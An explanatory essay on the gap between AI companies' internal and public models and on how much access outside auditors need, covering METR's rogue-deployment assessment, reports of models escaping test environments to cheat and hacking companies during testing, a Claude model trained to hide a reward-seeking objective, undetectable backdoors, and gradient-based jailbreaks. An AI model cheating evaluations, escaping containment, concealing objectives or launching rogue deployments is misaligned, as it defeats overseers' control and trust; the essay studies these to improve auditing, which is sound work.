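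METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why the period before a model's release worries safety researchers. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a model with access to a company's computers can do damage there even if it has no customers. Companies and their outside evaluators had nonetheless concentrated on testing models before public release, an approach that suits products such as cars or toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

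*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix and colleagues, 2025) describes two things that could go wrong when a company uses a model to do AI research. In the first case, the model has picked up goals that its makers did not intend and have not noticed. Because it writes code, produces training data and helps test the next model, it has many chances to pass those goals on or weaken the tests. The next model is more capable and does more of the work. After a few rounds, the staff may no longer be able to follow what their systems are doing, and outsiders would not know the work was happening. In the second case, the models obey perfectly and a handful of people gain enormous power before any government notices. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use a model and for what, and inform governments.

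Kokotajlo made a similar case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected a company close to AGI to confine the knowledge to a small group for fear of spies and rivals. Only the few safety experts inside that group could then check its plans, and they would work under time pressure beside colleagues who wanted to go ahead. Publication would let thousands of other scientists look for mistakes. It would also help competitors, a drawback he accepted.

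By the summer of 2026, AI models had hacked outside companies during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may therefore not represent the way companies use their models. Switching off safeguards in a test is a sound way to find out what a model can do, but it makes containment more important, and outsiders could not inspect the containment beforehand.

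### How far apart the internal and public models were

METR published a chart in November 2026 that made it possible to measure the gap at Anthropic. It appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and plots public and internal Claude models by date and capability. The measure is AECI, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes as Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch's index combines many tests into one number by assuming that a model's result on each of them follows

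result ≈ σ(a · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. A model can then receive a score even if it has not taken every test.

In November, Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to compare the best internal and the best public model on each day from late February to late September. If I is the internal score and P the public one, the average over T days is

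gap = [(I₁ − P₁) + (I₂ − P₂) + … + (I_T − P_T)] / T

The answer was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable, a public Mythos-class model. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the US government had placed export controls on Fable, so Anthropic did not choose all of the delay.

Five points mean little without a sense of scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates of how fast its scores have risen: 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year from then on. At the older pace, the gap is worth

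5 / 15.5 ≈ 0.32 years

or just under four months of progress. At the newer pace it is worth about two. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was roughly 8 points, so on an average day Anthropic's employees were ahead of the public by a little over half of that unusually large jump. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 8 points, or four months. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also uses internal tests, but the gap is clearly smaller than the one between open and closed models.

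The true figure could be larger. METR dated each internal model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier weeks when only a small team had it. An average over many kinds of test can also hide a much wider gap in one of them, such as hacking. The calculation stops in September. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) had reported in August that an Anthropic risk report mentioned an unreleased model better than its best public one. In December, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) counted three internal models in the company's new charts, dated August, September and November, none of which the public could use. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The loss curve that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier also includes an unreleased model from November, though it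 shows pretraining loss rather than test scores.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The widest outside review of internal models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the full reasoning traces that they hide from customers. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR also drew on its own tests, public documents and the findings of an exercise in which an embedded evaluator had attacked the defences.

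METR investigated whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive a determined effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

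The assessment covered companies instead of particular models, and METR intends to repeat it at intervals whether or not a release is planned. This approach suits internal use much better than a test tied to a launch. METR also did not need the companies' approval to publish the final text. But until it approved the use of its information, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and each could remove unpublished details about itself. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it depends on good relations with the companies. Four companies that volunteer on these terms may not be typical of the industry, so it is safest to treat the findings as a minimum.

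### Proposals to close the gap

The law only partly covers internal models. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model when they release it, but their summaries of the risks from internal use go to a state office, not to the public. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that rules that apply only at release could make matters worse by delaying the public version while the company keeps using the model itself.

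In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed a rule in December to limit how companies use unreleased models. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be public throughout the waiting period, which would last at least 90 days. A company could still take as long as it liked to prepare a release, and could make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. Brinton proposes a simpler rule with no waiting period, that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research.

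Patel expects the gap to widen otherwise. A release requires filters, legal work and training for tasks that customers care about, all of which take staff away from building the next model. As progress speeds up, the same delay also hides a larger difference in ability. He argues that public use would show people and governments what is coming and expose faults in time to correct them.

One objection to early release is that it gives dangerous abilities to criminals and hostile states. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a user seeking help with a bioweapon, he argues, they are unlikely to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. He therefore regards the problems of safe release as a subset of those of safe AI research.

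This argument is persuasive about monitoring but less so about misuse. A few hundred vetted employees could work fairly safely with a model that does exactly what its user asks, but on the open market the same model would serve a terrorist equally well. Removing the model's hidden goals would not reduce this danger, because it comes from the user. Patel's rule would not force a company to release such a model, since the company could keep it in-house and build the successor without its help. But a company in a race would be tempted to release the model early, with weak safeguards, to start the 90-day period. The rule would therefore need to be paired with a minimum standard for safeguards.

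How much a delay protects people depends on the danger. Constantin reports that in October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about four months after Mythos-class models went on general release. Holding back a model that is good at hacking gives defenders some months to repair their software, which is valuable if they have the model and use the time. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that biological weapons are harder to defend against, but that refusals can block attackers without hindering many defenders. It judges that delay reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over one to five years, and probably does harm in the long run because society meets each advance unprepared. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows internal use and development.

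According to the same article, the strongest argument against early release may instead be that rivals would use the model to speed up their own AI research. Patel proposes having the public version refuse such work. But the filters that do this also hinder evaluators, one of whom said that permanent restrictions like Fable's would be "pretty bad" for measuring how much AI speeds up research. Outsiders would then have a model for 90 days without being able to test its ability to speed up AI research, which is the ability the rule is about.

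Access for selected outsiders would avoid much of this difficulty. *Model access for third-parties* asks companies to give safety researchers, auditors and similar groups the same models as employees, at a price they can afford and without prohibitive safeguards. Giving access to a few hundred approved people carries a much smaller risk of misuse than giving it to everyone, though it would do less to inform the public. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes further and proposes requiring companies to offer each internal model to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to trusted evaluators. A company would gain less from building the best research tool if everyone else had it too. The essay concedes that this would probably speed up AI progress at first, because lagging companies could catch up.

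A version of Patel's rule that let vetted evaluators use the model without the research filters would be better than the original, but still hard to enforce. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but a regulator would also have to find out which model wrote the code and produced the data for the next one. That information is in the company's internal records, and querying the public model would not reveal it.

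## The argument that querying a model is not enough for an audit

Developers that let outsiders assess a closed model before its release usually give them little more access than a customer has. The outsiders send in text and read the output. Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that an audit done this way cannot be rigorous. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States were then writing rules that relied on audits, often without specifying what an auditor must be allowed to see. The 21 researchers, from universities, policy institutes and the evaluator Apollo Research, feared that the practices of the first voluntary audits would become the legal standard.

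### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Regulators and the public count on audits for trustworthy estimates of harm, and sometimes for explanations of automated decisions.
2. What an auditor can find out depends on the available techniques, and these depend on access.
3. Techniques that use only queries have serious limits, and sending more queries does not remove them.
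4. Techniques that use a model's internals, or records of how the developer made it, overcome some of these limits.
5. Developers can give this deeper access without an unacceptable risk of leaks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need extensive access to a model to scrutinize it closely. They also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, because readers otherwise cannot tell how far to trust a clean result. Whether developers can prevent leaks is a question of security engineering and law, separate from how useful the access is.

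The paper sorts auditing techniques by the access they need:

| Access | Techniques this adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Sets of test questions; attacks written by hand; attacks found by automated trial and error; attacks prepared on a different model |
| Grey-box | Attacks guided by output probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Attacks guided by gradients; attacks on the activations; interpretability; fine-tuning |
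| White-box | None, but the auditor can copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Review of methods and training data; tests aimed at gaps the developer left; reuse of the developer's code |

An auditor who can run any analysis on the developer's servers can therefore use the same techniques on this list as one who holds a copy of the weights. Outside-the-box access alone doesn't allow any queries, so an auditor with every document but no access to the model could not test it.

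### What querying misses

An auditor who can only query a model can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and so must rely on judgement about which ones matter. Casper and colleagues conclude that such testing cannot produce a general understanding of the model. They cite research in which it was unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

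Queries also test a whole product at once. A chatbot usually consists of a model and filters that check its inputs and outputs. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filters.

The choice of questions can bias an audit's result. A hiring system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on an applicant's sex in cases the test did not include. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

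Black-box audits are also weak at explaining decisions. The auditor looks for the cause of a decision by changing the input and watching whether the decision changes. If a lending system approves a refused applicant once the auditor alters the postcode, the auditor may conclude that the postcode caused the refusal, when the system was responding to the postcode in combination with other facts. Casper and colleagues report that many methods of this kind fail to identify causes reliably. Asking a language model for its reasons is no more reliable, because the reasons it gives often differ from the process that produced the answer.

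Finally, a failed query shows that something is wrong but not where in the model the problem lies. The developer's main option is then to train the model on the examples that failed, which may fix those examples without fixing the underlying problem. The refusals that developers train into language models are one such shallow repair, since several research groups removed them almost completely by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples.

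### How much a clean test proves

Casper and colleagues state that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A short calculation shows how little a clean test proves even when the assumptions are generous. Suppose that a model fails in a share p of all its uses, and that an auditor sends n queries picked at random from those uses. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

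(1 − p)ⁿ

At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 0.03% of the time. That still allows for up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and the auditor cannot tell from the test whether the true number is close to that or zero. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the auditor would need three million queries without a failure and a reliable way of judging every answer.

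The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble real use, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If the auditor tests only in English, the 0.03% applies only to English. The calculation also requires that the queries are independent of one another, that the auditor recognises every failure, and that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified alignment evaluations as tests. Attackers deliberately break the assumption about real use, because they look for prompts that cause failures and can reuse one that works as often as they like.

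A backdoor can put a failure entirely out of reach. If the trigger is a random string of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible triggers is

50,000⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10³⁷

Trying every candidate string at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²¹ years. This extreme case assumes that only the exact string works. A real trigger may be an ordinary phrase, or a near miss may partly set it off, and either would make the search much shorter.

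By the same formula, auditors are likely to find common faults. If a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, the chance that 500 random queries all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Querying works well for finding out what a model usually does, though it is a poor way to show that the model never does something.

### What deeper access adds

Even the output probabilities that come with grey-box access can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model would respond to a certain prompt with a particular dangerous sentence once in 100,000 tries. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of catching it. An auditor who can look up the probability of each token in that sentence gets the answer from a single run by multiplying them:

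p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

This works for one exact wording and one prompt, so the auditor still has to think of both.

Gradients help with finding the prompt. Training uses them to adjust the weights, but an auditor with white-box access can keep the weights fixed and calculate how to change the input so that a failure becomes more likely. For an image x, the simplest version is

x ← x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

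where J measures how close the model is to the failure in question and ε is a step too small for a person to notice. An auditor without the gradient could estimate it by nudging one number in the image at a time and watching J, if the system reveals enough to calculate J. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the full estimate takes 150,529 queries. White-box access provides the exact gradient for about the cost of a few. Cleverer estimates need far fewer queries than this, but Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

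Text is harder to attack because it is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. A common solution is to use the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, run the model on them and keep the best. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Human testers find other failures with readable prompts, so the two approaches work best together.

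Some of these strings also work on models other than the one they were developed on. In 2023, researchers built attacks on open models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. This is good evidence that gradients find real weaknesses. It also slightly weakens the case for access to closed models, since an auditor who cannot get a closed model's weights may be able to prepare the attack on an open model instead.

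An auditor can also leave the input alone and alter the activations:

h ← h + δ, where the size of δ is at most r

The auditor searches for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes it misbehave. An idea that takes a careful paragraph to express in a prompt may correspond to a simple shift in the activations, so this search can expose a hidden behaviour before anyone has found the words that trigger it. A model that resists all such changes has passed a harder test than any list of prompts. Some failures will be false alarms, though, because no text a user could type would produce the δ that caused them.

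Interpretability has a different aim. In a summary on Apollo Research's website, Casper and colleagues explain that good behaviour is more reassuring when the auditor also knows that the reasons behind it are sound. The paper's example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when a user mentions being liberal or conservative. With queries alone, the auditor can collect answers and look for pandering, and may simply have chosen the wrong questions. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to guess the user's politics from the numbers inside the network:

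probability that the user is conservative = σ(v · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, v and c are numbers that the probe learns, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If no classifier can do better than chance, the model has apparently not encoded the user's politics and so cannot tailor its answers to them. This would be much stronger evidence than many balanced answers.

The example is less convincing for a capable model than it first appears. A language model learns to predict what people write, and a person's politics help to predict it, so the probe will probably succeed. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers. A failed probe would also be inconclusive, because the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier misses. A careful black-box experiment may answer this particular question better.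 The auditor sends the same thousand questions twice, changing only the sentence about the user's politics, and compares the answers. The probe would be more useful if it showed where in the network to intervene, so that the auditor could erase the information and see whether the pandering stops.

In almost every test for dangerous abilities, auditors need to know whether a model that refuses a task is also unable to do it, and they can use fine-tuning to find out. They train the model briefly on examples of compliance and ask again. If a few dozen examples are enough to produce expert instructions, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. This matters most for models that someone might steal, that the developer may publish, or that customers can fine-tune themselves.

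Information from outside the model helps auditors decide where to look and trace a fault to its source. If the developer paid an unrepresentative group of people to rate answers, an auditor knows which biases to test for. If the developer shares its own test results, the auditor can concentrate on what it left out. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child sexual abuse material, that the people who built on those datasets had overlooked. After METR evaluated one of its models, Anthropic read the final report and realised that its staff could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about METR's approach, because getting a model to perform near its limits takes skills that are mostly found inside the companies.

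### Logic and tools

Part of the argument follows from logic alone. An auditor with white-box access can do everything an auditor with black-box access can, and more, so deeper access cannot reduce the evidence available. Similarly, a finite set of queries proves nothing about untried inputs unless the auditor assumes something about them.

Neither point shows that deeper access helps much. That depends on how much the tools find, which is a question for experiments. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools were immature in 2024. Nobody could produce a detailed account of the mechanisms inside a leading model, and researchers often judged interpretability methods by intuition because few practical benchmarks existed. Casper and colleagues also argued that outsiders cannot improve the tools without access, while the lack of good tools makes access look pointless. They may well be right,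 but this is an argument for giving access to researchers, and it does not make a white-box audit reliable today.

Better tools may also not remove every limit on querying. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The first result supports the claim that querying is insufficient, and the second suggests that access to the weights and training data may not be enough either.

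Casper and colleagues write that deeper access is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. Auditors also need money, computing power and a broad enough remit. The early outside audits of GPT-4 examined dangerous abilities, but apparently not discrimination or resistance to attack. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one.

They warn that a weak audit can do more harm than good, because it encourages people to trust a system on false grounds and takes pressure off its developer. This is a good reason to publish what access and methods were behind every result. But the warning also applies to audits that examine a model's internals. "We examined the network and found no sign of deception" sounds more reassuring than "we asked 10,000 questions", so it would mislead more people if the examination relied on an unreliable probe.

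### Audits for which querying may be enough

"Insufficient" has to mean insufficient for some purpose. The paper's title suggests that this covers every rigorous audit, but its formal conclusion is more modest: deeper access allows "substantially more scrutiny". Some audits do not need it. New York City has required since 2023 that an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias at least once a year. One of the required figures compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

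impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. To calculate this ratio, the auditor needs the tool's decisions and the applicants' details, but not gradients.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use this law as their main case. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they start by asking what minimum access an auditor needs, and they conclude that it is the ability to query the finished model. They reason that developers can train many different models from the same data, with the same method and architecture. An auditor who sees only these can spot warning signs, but must query the system on the market to test how it behaves.

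They also see practical advantages. Query access reveals few trade secrets. An auditor can use the same test on very different systems, repeat it after an update, and try situations that have not yet come up in real life. This last advantage matters in New York, where the rules favor data from real applicants but do not let auditors guess an applicant's race or sex. If too few applicants have stated theirs, the auditor may have to make up applicants and run them through the tool.

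Cen and Alur go too far when they say that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a developer could give the auditor a different version of the model or change it the following week. But they also say that querying is not always sufficient. It reveals nothing about what the developers intended, which American law often takes into account, or whether they worked responsibly. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 began to count an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like" when it ranked posts. Its data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have questioned the fivefold weight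 at the start.

Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption, as in a court. Suppose a rule tolerates one failure in a million uses. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to show otherwise, and the system still counts as compliant after 10,000 queries without a failure. If the law presumes that it does not comply, showing that the failure rate is below the limit takes about three million queries without a failure. When that is impractical, the audit needs other evidence and therefore deeper access. Querying may be enough for a hiring tool, where the worry is a common and measurable imbalance, but it usually won't be for a model that might help someone build a weapon, where a single failure could be a disaster.

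Google took a much stronger position in 2021, when the European Union consulted the public on its draft AI Act. It claimed that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote the claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is partly right, because queries reveal more about what a neural network does than the code that runs it. That code is fairly short and may be identical for a safe model and a dangerous one, since the behaviour depends on the weights. But Google compared queries only with source code, not with access to weights, gradients or training data. Training code can also reveal things that queries cannot establish, such as what the developer rewarded, and an auditor who has the code can still send queries.

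Like Google, groups representing other companies disliked the proposal. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which the Polish employers' organisation ZPP published that October, called the duty to reveal source code to market regulators disproportionate as drafted. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets these regulators demand the source code of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, only if they need it to judge compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. Regulators can therefore still obtain source code, but only as a last resort, roughly as Google wanted. Industry groups still objected in 2025. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) asked the EU to remove the source code provisions, and Bitkom (2025), which represents German technology companies, listed "unjustified access to source code" among the Act's unnecessary burdens.

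### Scales of access

Two papers from January 2026 define levels of increasingly deep access that companies and auditors could write into a contract. Casper is a co-author of both, so they develop his earlier argument more than they independently confirm it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the term isn't defined in detail. The paper separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

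| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusals or filters and from different stages of training; full reasoning traces | System prompt; sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they work; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
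| AL2 | Output probabilities; fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings and tools of the released system | At least 20 working days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; complete internal test reports; rules for staff access | More than 20 working days | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

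AL1 is black-box access, but it gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. An evaluator who can switch off the filters can test the model without them, and one who can query a version that doesn't refuse can often tell whether the model is unable to do something or only unwilling, without any fine-tuning. So developers could remove two of the obstacles that Casper and colleagues described without sharing the model's weights, though hidden triggers and unreliable explanations would remain.

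Giving evaluators more time may be the easiest improvement. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, and would have little time to use gradients or read a thousand pages of documents. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could offer AL2 immediately. They regard AL3 as experimental because, in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. They acknowledge that others may read the code of practice differently.

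Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the company as well as the model, because an auditor can examine one model perfectly and still be wrong about the company, for instance if the company uses a different model internally. Of the 37 things they list that auditors might ask for, only seven concern direct access to AI systems, such as queries, fine-tuning and weights. The rest include records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes, and interviews and even casual conversations with staff.

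They also grade audits by how much confidence a reader should have in the findings:

| Level | Typical length | Access to systems | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
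| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot test. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which closes the gap in Cen and Alur's guarantee. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They guess that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, which is little for a frontier developer. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote. They say that if a company refuses access without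 a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

The labels are still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as part of black-box access, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists them under grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, but the 2024 paper classified it as requiring at least de facto white-box access. The label "grey-box" could therefore describe very different examinations, so readers of an audit report also need a list of what the auditors were able to do.

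## Experiments on how much deeper access helps an auditor

Researchers can test whether deeper access helps auditors by building a model with a known fault, giving auditors different kinds of access to it, and counting how many find the fault. So far, access has sometimes made a large difference, but the kind of access that mattered has varied between experiments. In several experiments, a well-designed set of queries worked better than tools that read a model's activations.

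### A model trained to hide its objective

The best-known experiment is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for acting on 47 of them. The model also began to act on the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim. Finally, they trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

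Four teams that knew nothing about this training had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into thousands of features that people can often label. The fourth team could only send queries, and it failed, probably because the model's habits, which also included asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, have no obvious connection. Claims about reward models in the training documents link them. Someone who searches those documents for "chocolate" soon finds the explanation, while a team limited to queries has to guess it.

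This result, often cited as evidence for white-box access, comes from only four teams. The winners had access to both the weights and the training data, which the losers lacked, so the game could not show which made the difference. Later evidence points mostly to the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that let auditors win this game worked by helping them trace the strange behaviour back to the training documents. The game therefore supports outside-the-box access at least as much as access to weights.

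Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran a version of the game with AI agents as auditors and withheld the training data. They also gave some agents a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy (AV) receives a list of activations h and writes a description of it in English. The second copy (AR) receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

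error = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The second copy cannot recover h well from a description that leaves out something important, so the descriptions should become more informative as training goes on. Agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. So the activations contain usable evidence of the objective, but an auditor who relied on them still failed at least 85% of the time. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that anyone with the training data can find the same fault in seconds with a keyword search.

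Training data will not always help an auditor this much. In this game it contained a clear explanation because the researchers had put one there. Anthropic points out that in practice the responsible documents might be extremely rare, or no particular documents might be responsible. A keyword search also requires some idea of which word to look for.

### What access is worth in queries and computing power

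A company that refuses to share activations might still allow more queries, so it would be useful to know how many extra queries make up for the missing activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Cen and Alur had earlier argued that an auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to query the finished model.

In place of a human auditor they used a probe, here a small neural network trained for one auditing task. It receives whatever the auditor can obtain from the audited model and returns an estimate of what the auditor wants to know. They varied three things:

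- **Access (ℓ):** at the lowest level the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the score or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels add the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data (n):** the number of queries, or of recorded conversations.
- **Compute (p):** the number of weights in the probe.

The researchers ran the experiment 64 times for each combination, with different random choices, and recorded the quality of the audit, P(ℓ, n, p). They drew curves through the combinations that gave equal quality, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

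The curves use whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data. This makes every point look better than a real auditor could expect, because the auditor would not know beforehand which run would be best. But a more effective method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

For two of the tasks, the measure of quality is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

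| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with all but the smallest probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
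| Detect lies | 4 language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first layer of activations, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The classifiers were tiny networks with five inputs, trained on artificial data so that their gaps covered a wide range. The probe received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. A short calculation shows why the number of queries matters so much here. If a classifier says yes to about half of each group, and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups, the typical sampling error in the gap is

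√(0.25 / (n/2) + 0.25 / (n/2)) = 1/√n

which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for a hundred. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so activations add little. This fits New York's rules for hiring tools, which ask for much the same kind of figure. The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits, because an auditor can subtract one average from another without a neural network.

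**Manipulation.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a query other than the auditor's. A probe that received only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the score behind each prediction raised the average by 0.08, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and probably retains more information about it, added another 0.05. The probe therefore needed deeper access to score above 0.50, but even with all these gains the average was only about 0.69, which is far from reliable.

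The task assumes that the developer runs the model and passes on the results. An auditor who could run the model independently would send it the same query and compare the answers. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, but their result is a good argument for letting auditors run the model themselves, provided they can confirm that it is the right model.

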